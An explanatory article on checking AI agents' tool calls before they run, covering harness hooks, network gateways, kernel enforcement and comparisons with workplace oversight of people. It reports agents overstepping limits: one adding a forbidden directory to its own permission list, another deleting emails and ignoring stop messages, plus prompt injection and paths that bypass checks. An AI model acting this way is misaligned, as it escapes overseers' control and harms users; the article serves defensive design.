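# Checking an AI agent's actions before they run

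## How an AI agent acts, and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions in a loop. People use agents to write and test code, sort email, query databases and operate websites. The model produces only text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, and because these are separate steps, a developer can put a check between them. A runtime control is any system that checks an agent's actions while the agent is working. The simplest kind shows a person the agent's proposed command and waits for them to approve or reject it. Others apply fixed rules or pass the command to a second AI model for review.

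The software around the model is the harness. It runs the loop, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the loop as planning, acting and observing, repeated as the task goes on. The model does the planning. The harness translates its output into actions, and the outcomes of those actions back into input. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, write the same loop as an algorithm, which in simplified form runs:

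```
messages = [system prompt, user's request]
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    output = model(messages)
    add output to messages
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run the tool with the given arguments
        add result to messages
    if the task is complete: stop
```

The list of messages is the model's context, the only input it has for producing the next output. The system prompt at the top contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a program the harness can run, such as a file editor, a web search or a shell (a computer's command line). A tool call is a structured request that names one tool and its arguments. The model performs only the line of the loop that produces an output. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that the model "never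 runs anything on its own".

### One request through the loop

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote ones with their team on a server. The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The example is based on an entry in Anthropic's internal incident log.

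On the first pass the context holds the system prompt and the programmer's four words. The model emits a tool call that lists the remote branches. The harness parses the call, runs the listing command and adds the names to the context. The repository has not changed. On the next pass the model has the names to work with, picks out those that fit a pattern, and emits another call. With invented branch names, it might look like this:

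```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": {
    "command": "git push origin --delete old-login old-search test-import"
  }
}
```

The `name` field selects the tool, here a shell, and `input` holds the arguments. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the `id` lets the developer's software match the result to the request. If the command runs, it deletes three branches from the team's server.

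At this point the call is only a few lines of text in the harness's memory, and if the harness does nothing with it, the branches remain unchanged. This is an interception point, a place between the model's decision and its effect where software can inspect, change or stop an action. There are later interception points in the network and the operating system, and each provides different information about the action.

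Claude Code lets developers add their own checks at this point through "hooks", which run at fixed moments. Anthropic describes one type that runs after the model has created the tool's parameters and before the harness processes the call. The harness passes the call to the hook as structured data, and the hook can return a decision. If the hook denies the call, Anthropic says, the harness blocks it and shows the model the reason. Returning nothing does not approve the call, which then goes through the ordinary permission rules.

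Developers can't check some tool calls before they run. Anthropic's servers carry out web searches and certain kinds of code execution, and usually finish before the developer's software receives the response. A check in the developer's harness can then only examine a record of what already happened.

Every check ends in one of three verdicts. "Allow" means the harness runs the call. "Deny" means it does not, and the model usually receives the refusal as the tool's result so it can try another approach. "Ask" means the harness waits for a person to decide. The policy is the set of rules that assigns these verdicts to actions.

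Two products can use the same verdicts and still apply the same policy differently. Anthropic says Claude Code checks rules in the order deny, ask, allow and applies the first match. Docker's *Permissions* documentation gives the order for its agent software as deny, allow, ask. If a policy allows every `git` command but asks before any `git push`, Claude Code would ask the programmer before running the deletion above. Docker's software would apply the broad allow rule first, and the branches would be deleted.

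### Four ways to the same tool call

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could produce this deletion.

One cause is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's examples include the branch incident and an agent using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what the action will affect. It might treat the branches as its own when colleagues are still working on them. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads in order to redirect what it does. For example, a file in the repository could contain an instruction to delete branches. The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

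The structured data would be identical in all four cases, so a check on the action can work without diagnosing which case it is. Anthropic's approach is to block the action in all four. Its system would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.

The cause of an unwanted action still matters when designing the check. Overeager actions involve no hostile reasoning that a monitor could detect, so the check has to compare the action with what the user authorised. With prompt injection, a reviewer that reads the planted text may also be manipulated by it. Developers cannot solve this by training models to ignore everything they read during a task, because agents need to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu,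 Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that this documentation also changes an agent's behaviour. The paper distinguishes harmful instructions from useful ones by where they came from and how much they change the agent's behaviour, but current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

### Deciding and enforcing

The reference monitor has been computer security's standard for checkers of this kind since the early 1970s. It came out of work on shared military computers, whose designers had to assume that someone with a legitimate account might be hostile. A reference monitor must meet four requirements, and agent systems can fail to meet any of them.

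A check must run on every action it is meant to cover. Some Claude Code hooks depend on an outside server, and Anthropic notes that if the server is not connected, the hook produces an error and execution continues.

No action may bypass the check. If the agent in the branch example also had a browser logged in to the site that hosts the repository, it could delete branches there without going through a check on shell commands.

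The check must be tamper-proof. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes an agent that could edit its own configuration. When a user wanted a new file in a home directory that was off limits to the agent, the agent added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and went ahead.

Finally, people must be able to analyse and test the monitor thoroughly enough to know that it works. Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a language model as the monitor on this point, because the same prompt can yield different outputs and nobody can prove that a model will always apply a policy correctly. If a monitor denied 99% of unauthorised requests and attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

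Pirch and colleagues apply the same standard. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which programs reach files and the network. They examined four OpenClaw-style agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines with access to files, email and a shell. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming material. An operating system separates these two kinds of code so that compromising a program does not also compromise the access rules.

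The objection to probabilistic monitors is weaker when a design separates the part that decides from the part that enforces. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide to network security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The decision point contains a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which passes it on as a command. The enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. In the branch example, the harness is the enforcement point because it holds the call. The decision can come from a rule list, a person or a reviewer model running elsewhere. A reviewer model may make the wrong decision, but the agent cannot skip the review as long as ordinary code holds the call until a decision arrives.

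Enforcement also has a limit, because a check cannot control what happens after it lets something through. NIST illustrates this with an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area and the checkpoint cannot apply further rules to them. Likewise, once a harness has allowed a script to run, that check no longer applies to what the script does.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent decides to do. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxes, which determine what the agent can touch, from approvals, which determine when it must ask. The deletion command would fail inside a sandbox with no connection to the team's server, even if a carelessly written policy had allowed it.

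The timing of a check matters as much as its position. A check before execution can prevent the three branches from being deleted. Monitoring during execution helps with slow actions, such as a large upload that an enforcement point can cut off halfway, but deleting three branches leaves little time to step in. Logs come too late to save the branches, but the team can use them to see what was deleted, and NIST describes using later analysis of such records to refine the policy. A check after one action can still prevent the next one. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, scans tool call results for signs of prompt injection before they enter the agent's context.

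### Why an instruction in the prompt does not enforce anything

Developers also write instructions such as "never delete remote branches" in the system prompt. This is much simpler than checking actions before they run, and it helps, but the instruction only becomes part of the model's input. The harness will still run a deletion if the model emits one. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

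A model receives its system prompt, stored memory and tool output as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, observes that a claim of authority inside untrusted content is just more tokens under the attacker's control. Labels within the sequence may influence the model, but nothing enforces them as a boundary.

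An instruction can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older context to make room. Her restriction existed only as text in that context, so compaction could remove it. In a post that Willison reproduced on his weblog, she explained that her instruction was lost this way. The agent started deleting emails and continued through several messages telling it to stop, and Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer.

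In tests, written rules reduced agents' violations but did not eliminate them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300. Some of the remaining violations may reflect ignorance more than disobedience, because the experimenters withheld facts the agents needed to apply the rules. Newer models still violate instructions. In *MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark that tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final response but violated an instruction. The benchmark's designers added instructions to make tasks harder, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

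Hossain and Mahmud compared written bans with a check in code. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a tool for editing its own configuration, along with requests that could lead it to loosen one of six protected settings. Half of the requests named the change, and the rest asked only for an outcome, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. The table gives the number of cases in which a protected value ended up in the file.

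| Defence | Request names the change | Request describes a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt names the forbidden settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt describes the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Both prompts together | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Check in code at the point of writing | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each ban worked against requests that used its own vocabulary and had no measurable effect on the rest. There were only six wordings of each type, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the reversal between the two prompts is hard to explain by chance.

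The zeros in the bottom row follow from the code, which blocks the write regardless of why the model attempted it. A model that never attempted the write would also score zero, so Hossain and Mahmud counted attempts too. In 167 cases with the check in place, this model and a smaller one together tried to write a protected value 65 times and never succeeded. But the check covers only one tool, so an agent that also has a shell can bypass it by rewriting the configuration file directly.

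## Where a check can be placed and which actions it sees

Every check on an agent runs at some point in the agent's loop and in some layer of the system. The point in the loop, such as just before a tool call runs or just after its result comes back, determines whether the check can still stop the action. The layer, which can be the network, the harness or the operating system, determines which actions reach the check and how much information comes with them.

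### Moments in the loop

Claude Code can run a developer's hook at more than thirty moments, and a hook can block something at about half of them, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. These matter most for controlling actions:

| Moment | What the hook receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The user submits a prompt | The prompt | Block it or add context |
| The model proposes a tool call | Tool name, arguments, session details | Allow, deny, ask, or rewrite the arguments |
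| A sub-agent starts | The sub-agent's type | Record the start, but not block it |
| A tool call succeeds | Arguments and result | Replace the result before the model reads it |
| A batch of parallel calls finishes | The whole batch | Stop the loop before the next model call |

The hook that runs before a tool call receives the command, the working directory and the path to the session transcript, so it can look up what the user asked for. Claude Code converts the paths in file operations to absolute paths before the hook runs, so a rule that protects a folder applies however the model wrote the path. A shell command can also come with a short description of what it does, but the model writes that description, so a check should not rely on it.

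Several hooks can examine the same call. If they disagree, Anthropic ranks their verdicts in the same order as its permission rules, with deny first and allow last. A hook can also rewrite the call's arguments, and Claude Code then applies its permission rules to the new version. In auto mode, a second model may already have reviewed the original call. Claude Code can then refuse the rewritten call, because the review covered a different command.

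A hook that runs after a tool call can only influence what happens next. It can replace the tool's output, for example to remove a password or a planted instruction before the model reads it. Anthropic warns that this changes only what the model receives. It doesn't undo any files the tool has written or requests it has sent.

An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own loop. In Claude Code, this delegation is a tool call whose arguments contain the sub-agent's instructions, so a hook can deny it like any other call, but only before the sub-agent begins to start. The session's hooks also run on the sub-agent's tool calls, with an identifier for the agent that made each call. Other harnesses may not apply their checks to sub-agents, and a sub-agent on another machine may run in a different harness.

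A hook tied to one tool does not cover other ways of producing the same effect. When a user mentions a file in a prompt, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents directly, so a hook on the file-reading tool does not run. Similarly, a hook on the file-editing tool does not run when a shell command rewrites the file. Anthropic also offers a hook that responds to any change in a watched file, whatever caused it, but it runs after the change and cannot block it.

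A check also needs a rule for what happens when the check itself fails. By default, Claude Code continues when a hook fails, but developers can set most hooks that run before a tool call to block the call instead. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime controls, forbids any mode in which a failure lets actions skip the policy.

### The network gateway

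Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting a harness to tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine as the harness or on a remote one. A gateway checks the traffic between the harness and these servers.

Microsoft (2026) released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April, with adapters for several agent frameworks. When the harness connects to a tool server, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, which normally go straight into the model's context. Microsoft says the toolkit scans them before they get there, looking for hidden instructions and for names that imitate a trusted tool.

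When the model later calls a tool, such as `delete_file`, the toolkit checks the tool and its arguments against the organisation's rules, which developers can write in any of three formats. It then allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call goes ahead, the toolkit inspects the server's response before the agent receives it. It logs every attempt and decision, and each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so later tampering is detectable.

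The toolkit checks each call separately. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a policy that allows an agent to read a database and to post messages in Slack. The agent could then post the customer list to a public channel, because each step is permitted and the toolkit doesn't check the two together. Policies for sequences of calls were still on the roadmap in April 2026. The log records what the agent attempted and what the toolkit decided, but doesn't verify what happened in the outside system.

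Configuration is also a weak point. The toolkit denies a call if an error occurs while it evaluates a rule. But if a developer forgets to load any policy files, it allows every call, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies any action unless a rule explicitly allows it.

A gateway receives the complete structured call, and Errico notes that developers can install one with little change to the agent beyond the address it connects to. It does not receive the user's original request unless the application passes it along, and it receives nothing about shell commands, local files, direct database connections or ordinary web requests. The branch deletion in the earlier example ran through a shell on the programmer's machine, so it would not have passed through the gateway. If the agent had used a tool server from the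 site that hosts the repository, the gateway would have received the call, including the branch names.

### Inside the harness

A check in the harness can cover every call the harness dispatches, including calls to local tools. It also has access to the conversation, so it can compare the deletion command with the words "clean up old branches". Some harnesses make this check central to their design. In *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), for example, the model only proposes actions, and the host application authorises them.

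Errico rates a check inside the harness highest for context. It can draw on the original request, earlier actions, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, its written reasoning. But it covers only code that goes through it. A developer might add a tool later and forget to connect it to the check, or a library might call an outside service directly.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a check of this kind that works with 14 agent frameworks. It modifies the libraries that an agent's code uses to communicate with the model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the tool name and arguments to a separate service outside the agent's software. The service extracts all the text in the arguments, including deeply nested text, compares it with known attack patterns and applies the policy. It returns allow, block or pending, and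 the agent stays paused while a pending call waits for a person's decision.

In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from documented techniques and also wrote the detection patterns, so this result shows that interception works but is weak evidence that AEGIS would block unfamiliar attacks. AEGIS does not check calls made outside the modified libraries.

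A policy engine can also run in the agent's process at the point where the harness invokes a tool. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, November 2026), a study of what different placements cover, lists such engines separately because they read different information. It says an engine at this point can read the argument values, such as a file path, but not the tool's name or the session. That is probably not true of every such engine, because *guardscope* puts a system called Progent in this group and describes its rules as referring to tool names.

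A company whose staff use an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers can't place a check in any of these positions, because it controls neither the network path nor the code. Errico proposes that vendors call a customer's policy service before each action and wait for the answer, much as many services already let customers bring their own login system. The customer would have to trust the vendor to make this call every time.

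### The kernel

On Linux, developers can use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, to check a program's requests to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. Such a check can cover the agent's process and every process it starts, regardless of which tool or script the agent used. For the branch deletion, it could record that `git` started with certain arguments and connected to a server. It would not have access to the programmer's request, and it could not read the contents of an encrypted connection.

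Errico concludes that a kernel check cannot satisfy AARM on its own because it cannot judge actions that depend on context, such as sending data to an outside address after reading sensitive files. A later system, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), handles part of this case. It attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, and the labels spread as data moves between them. A process that reads a password file picks up that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to an outside server.

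So a kernel check can track history, but it has no access to the purpose of an action, and the same label would block a transfer the user had asked for. Labels also accumulate over a long session and can restrict more and more of what the agent touches. Starting a fresh subprocess is a practical remedy.

ActPlane's rules can block an operation before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or let it proceed and send the agent a message. One rule kills any process that attempts to commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts, and any rules it adds can only be stricter. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, and a rule that names one program does not cover a different program with the same effect.

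Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects to find out what rules people want enforced. Of the 1,361 rules, 17% concerned reasoning or style and had no effect that the operating system could detect. Another 38% required reading the contents of files. The remaining 607, about 45%, concerned a command, a file access, a connection or the order of such events. Even complete kernel coverage would therefore leave more than half of the 1,361 rules to other checks.

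Zheng and colleagues then compared ActPlane with three checks on tool calls: a language model that reviewed each call, pattern matching, and FIDES, which tracks how information flows between calls. For each of 38 rules, they created five sample runs, two that complied and three that broke the rule. One violation used a tool call directly, one happened inside a script, and one came from a file whose purpose looked harmless.

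| Check | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviewing each call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of runs, against 45–49% for the checks on tool calls. The two approaches did about equally well on direct violations. The difference came from the scripts and disguised files, where the action happened after the tool call had passed inspection. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so the overall gap is a poor estimate of the difference for an agent that rarely runs scripts.

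A violation counts as "resolved" only if the agent ended up following the rule, so the row without explanations understates how many violations ActPlane caught. It caught 86 without explanations and 88 with them. The agent complied in only 27 cases when ActPlane refused without giving a reason, and in 86 when it gave one, such as "run the tests first".

Explanations may also disrupt compliant runs. ActPlane disrupted 18 such runs with explanations and only one without them, possibly because agents act on a mistaken explanation but work around an unexplained error. In 17 of the 18 cases, the rule was too broad. Another AI agent had translated the rules from ordinary language, so the result depends on how well it did so.

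### Which paths reach which check

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect and worked out which paths pass through a check in each of eight placements. The eight are no check at all, three gateway arrangements, the harness's own permissions, those permissions with a gateway in front, a policy engine in the agent's process, and the kernel. The table shows four of them. The "full gateway" carries calls to local tool servers and blocks all outgoing connections that don't go through it. "Blocked" means that something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action regardless of the policy's rules.

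| Path to an effect | Plain gateway | Full gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request through another local program | No | No | No | Yes |
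| Call to a remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through pipes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
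| Background process that outlives its call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

A plain gateway always checks one path, a full gateway checks three, and harness permissions check five. A check in the kernel could cover 13, but only if someone attaches a hook for every kind of event involved.

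Checks that see more actions tend to have less information about each one. Suppose an agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`. A gateway receives a call to `read_file` with that path, and the harness also has the session the call belongs to. A kernel check gets a record that some process opened the path. Unrelated programs on the same machine produce similar records, and nothing in the records identifies the tool call or the task. So "yes" in the kernel column often means that a check could observe the connection or file access behind an action, but could not tell what the agent was doing.

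Five paths bypass every check above the kernel, whether in a gateway or in the harness: operations by the harness process itself, requests through another local program, scheduled tasks, background processes and requests from a tool server. Harness checks cover five other paths, including all three that a full gateway checks. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the upper layers gives a check more detail but does not cover more paths.

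That is slightly too pessimistic, because a full gateway blocks direct network connections, which harness permissions alone do not. Blocking these connections can matter as much as checking them. A gateway may also check protocol requests and calls made by other tools, depending on how developers connect it. Toyoda and colleagues mark both as unchecked when a harness has a gateway in front of it, but don't explain why the gateway could no longer check them.

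For one of the five paths, operations by the harness process itself, the answer also depends on the product. The paper gives Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples, but according to Anthropic's documentation, hooks run before those tools and receive the file path. The "no" in that row fits a harness that accesses files without dispatching a tool call, so developers should check whether theirs does.

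The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. The researchers compiled it from existing harnesses in discussion with two AI models, and each side proposed paths and reviewed the other's. This is a reasonable way to find common paths, but it cannot rule out others.

### What the test runs measured

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions through each. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. The software replayed the actions in a fixed order with no model involved, so every run was the same.

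An action that bypasses a check leaves no entry in the check's log, so the researchers compared each log with the records of a separate sensor in the kernel. Before measuring, they made each check refuse one forbidden action, so they would not mistake a check that had failed to start for one with poor coverage. When a check reported a denial, they used the kernel records to confirm that the action had not happened.

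| Placement and software | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway (Microsoft's toolkit) | Remote calls checked | None checked |
| Gateway with other connections blocked (same toolkit) | Remote calls checked | None checked, two blocked |
| Full gateway (same toolkit) | All checked | None checked, two blocked |
| Permissions of the Pi harness | All checked | None checked |
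| Kernel (ActPlane) | None checked | Seven checked |

Microsoft's toolkit covered different shares of the workload depending on the network around it, although the software did not change. A claim that a product checks an agent's actions therefore means little without a description of how it is installed. The plain gateway gave identical results with a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that placement, not the harness, determined the outcome.

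ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one, which is far short of the 13 paths in the earlier table. It missed eight actions, consisting of all seven tool calls, which a kernel check could in principle observe as network or local traffic, and one network transmission of a type ActPlane had no hook for. The earlier table describes the best a kernel check could do, while this run reflects the hooks in one version of one product.

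That version was also hard to install. It loaded on only one of the three Linux kernels the researchers tried, and in a mode that relies on tracepoints. Zheng and colleagues write that ActPlane uses tracepoints to observe operations and to kill a process after an operation, and uses a different mechanism to block operations in advance. A process killed afterwards may already have done some damage.

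The harness and the kernel missed mostly different actions. The harness checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane, in the kernel, checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, but nobody ran both at once.

The workload exercised only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls through pipes, operations by the harness process itself, and direct network connections. The results for the other 11 come only from analysis. They include every "depends" entry in the table and the results for four of the five paths that no upper layer reaches. The untested paths also include shell commands started by a tool call, which is how the branch deletion happened.

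"Checked" has a narrow meaning in this study. It means that the action crossed a point where a policy could have stopped it, and it does not mean that the policy made the right decision. A harness with a rule allowing every `git` command would have checked the branch deletion and let it through. If *c* is the share of dangerous actions that reach a check and *m* is its miss rate on those, the miss rate for the whole system is

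1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

If 90% of dangerous actions reach a reviewer and it misses 10% of those, 19% of dangerous actions go uncaught overall. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 10% that never reach it. Counting the paths in the table is not a way to estimate *c*, because agents use some paths constantly and others almost never. If an agent's only tools are on remote servers and every other connection is blocked, a gateway that checks one path in 15 could cover nearly everything the agent does.

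Toyoda and colleagues classified products, and gateways were the largest group. ActPlane was the only policy engine they found that enforces rules in the kernel. They recommend pairing harness checks with kernel monitoring. Errico arrives at a similar arrangement, in which a gateway or harness check evaluates the action in context and a kernel check enforces absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on access to certain files. The two layers do not share an identifier for an action, so software has to use process, target and time to match a kernel record with the tool call that caused it.

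## How overseeing agents differs from overseeing people at computers

Organisations controlled what employees could do on computers long before AI agents existed, and many agents now run under an employee's account with the same controls. But when an agent is about to delete three branches, its harness already holds the command as text, whereas when a programmer decides to delete them, software has nothing to check until the programmer types the command or clicks a button.

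### How organisations oversee people

Permissions are the most basic method. A person logs in, and the system compares each request with what that person may access. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, describes this as controlling access between subjects (users or programs acting for them) and objects (such as files and devices). The rules can depend on the person's role or location, or on the time of day. A permission check can stop an action before it takes effect, but it doesn't evaluate the action's purpose, so a programmer with permission to delete branches can also delete the wrong ones.

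Administrators can create accounts, reset passwords and change security settings, so organisations put tighter limits on their sessions. The General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), a guide for US agencies, recommends managing these users as separate identities, limiting how long their logins last, and logging and auditing what they do. Shorter sessions would not prevent one of the accidents it describes, in which an administrator deletes all data with a single command.

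Activity monitoring records what people do after they log in. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) covers US agencies with classified networks. These agencies must be able to record keystrokes, screens, files and the full content of emails and chats. Analysts write logical rules, called triggers, that raise an alert when the recorded activity matches them. Behaviour analytics compares activity with a person's usual pattern and might flag a login at an unusual hour.

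Even a complete recording of someone's keystrokes doesn't show why they opened a file. Analysts have to infer the reason from other evidence, such as personnel records. The guide lists disciplinary statements, travel vouchers and deductions from pay to settle debts among the useful ones.

Data-loss filters examine information as it moves, especially when it is about to leave the organisation. NIST describes filters that check file types and sizes or search for particular words. Writing rules for images and free text is harder, and organisations can send these to a human reviewer. A filter can't read an encrypted file, so the organisation has to decrypt it or block it.

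An organisation can require two authorised people to approve its most sensitive actions in advance. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and weighing the risk of delay in emergencies that need an immediate response. The wider principle is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job so that nobody can abuse it alone. For example, the people who manage access should not also manage its auditing, according to the control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*.

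| Method | What it examines | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Who is asking, and for which resource | When the request reaches the resource |
| Privileged-session limits | An administrator's login | At login and when the time runs out |
| Logs and behaviour analytics | Recorded activity | After the act, sometimes within moments |
| Data-loss filters | Content in transit | As the content moves |
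| Two-person approval | A stated proposal | Before the act |

When people work at computers, only two-person approval lets someone examine a proposed action, because the first person must state what they intend to do. It is too slow to use for every action, so organisations reserve it for a few.

Investigations that start from logs can take weeks. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 354 organisations and 7,490 incidents caused by careless staff, malicious staff or outsiders with stolen credentials. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident in 2025, down from 81 in 2024, and contained only 13% in under 30 days. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study, and every organisation in it had suffered at least one material incident. The figures therefore describe how long serious cases last and exclude mistakes fixed the same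 afternoon.

### Where agents are easier to oversee

An agent's harness produces a written proposal for every tool call it dispatches, which makes the agent's actions easier to review before they run. Software could hold a person's typed commands for review in the same way, so this advantage is easy to overstate. But people also work in browsers and many other programs, few of which produce a written proposal.

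A machine-readable proposal can still be hard to interpret. An agent can write the same deletion as a shell command in many ways, and a rule that looks for one of them may miss the others. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent submit a structured record instead of a command. The record names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths, so checking it doesn't require working out what a shell command would do. Organisations could ask employees to fill in such a form for every file they touch, but it would take up too much of their working time.

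Pausing an agent also causes little disruption. A person who waits an hour for approval loses their train of thought or starts looking for a way around the process, whereas an agent's context is unchanged and the harness can resume the loop. But the outside world may change during the pause. If a colleague adds work to one of the three branches, the approval is based on old information, and the harness should check again before it runs the command.

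The context also holds the user's request and the agent's earlier actions in one record, which investigators of human conduct rarely have. Collecting this record intrudes less on employees than recording their screens. Data from monitoring employees can damage careers, so the National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants lawyers to review monitoring triggers, and it describes agencies that have supervisors or peers check on the analysts. An agent has no private life to expose, although its transcripts may contain other people's emails and files.

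Keeping a full record takes some engineering. Jing found that when two processes wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. Locking the file during each write reduced the loss to zero but made writes about 4.5 times slower. An organisation that runs many agents at once could easily lose records this way without noticing, because a missing record doesn't trigger a warning.

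One check can cover every copy of an agent. US agencies have to train each employee with a security clearance within 30 days of starting work and every year after that, and some employees will still forget what they were taught. A new rule in a shared harness applies to every agent using that harness from the next tool call. But a mistake in the rule also affects every agent, whereas a hundred employees would probably not all misread an instruction in the same way.

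Copies of a model don't always behave alike. When Jing gave three models the same cases five times each, with the randomness setting at zero, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Seeing one copy handle a task safely is therefore weak evidence that another copy will.

### Where agents are harder to oversee

The most obvious difficulty is that agents act so quickly. A process that takes 67 days to contain an incident is of little use when an agent can delete a database in seconds. Limits on session length also lose much of their value, because an agent can do far more in an hour than an administrator can. Triggers based on unusual working hours lose much of their value too, since an agent may have no usual hours.

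Software checks can at least handle the volume. In a run of almost 24 hours, Jing's system processed 118,648 actions, or about 1.4 a second, with one recorded failure. A person could not read proposed actions at that rate, so software has to judge most of them.

If a coding agent deletes branches using a programmer's login, the team's server records that the programmer deleted them. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability, and an agent using a person's login has much the same effect. It also makes behaviour analytics less reliable, because the account's usual pattern now combines the person's activity with the agent's.

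The login usually gives an agent far more access than its task requires. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its present task needs, it should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. With the user's login, it can do anything the user can do on the site. The right permissions change again if the user then asks for a summary of the issue. An agent's task may last two minutes, whereas employers set an employee's permissions for a job that lasts months or years.

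Giving the agent its own account solves the problem of attribution. The General Services Administration already allows for this by including accounts owned by machines and "digital workers" in its definition of a privileged account. But guidance on insider risk has been slow to cover agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added material on AI to its insider-threat guide in 2026, but that material covered people using AI to deceive employees, not the risk from agents themselves, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

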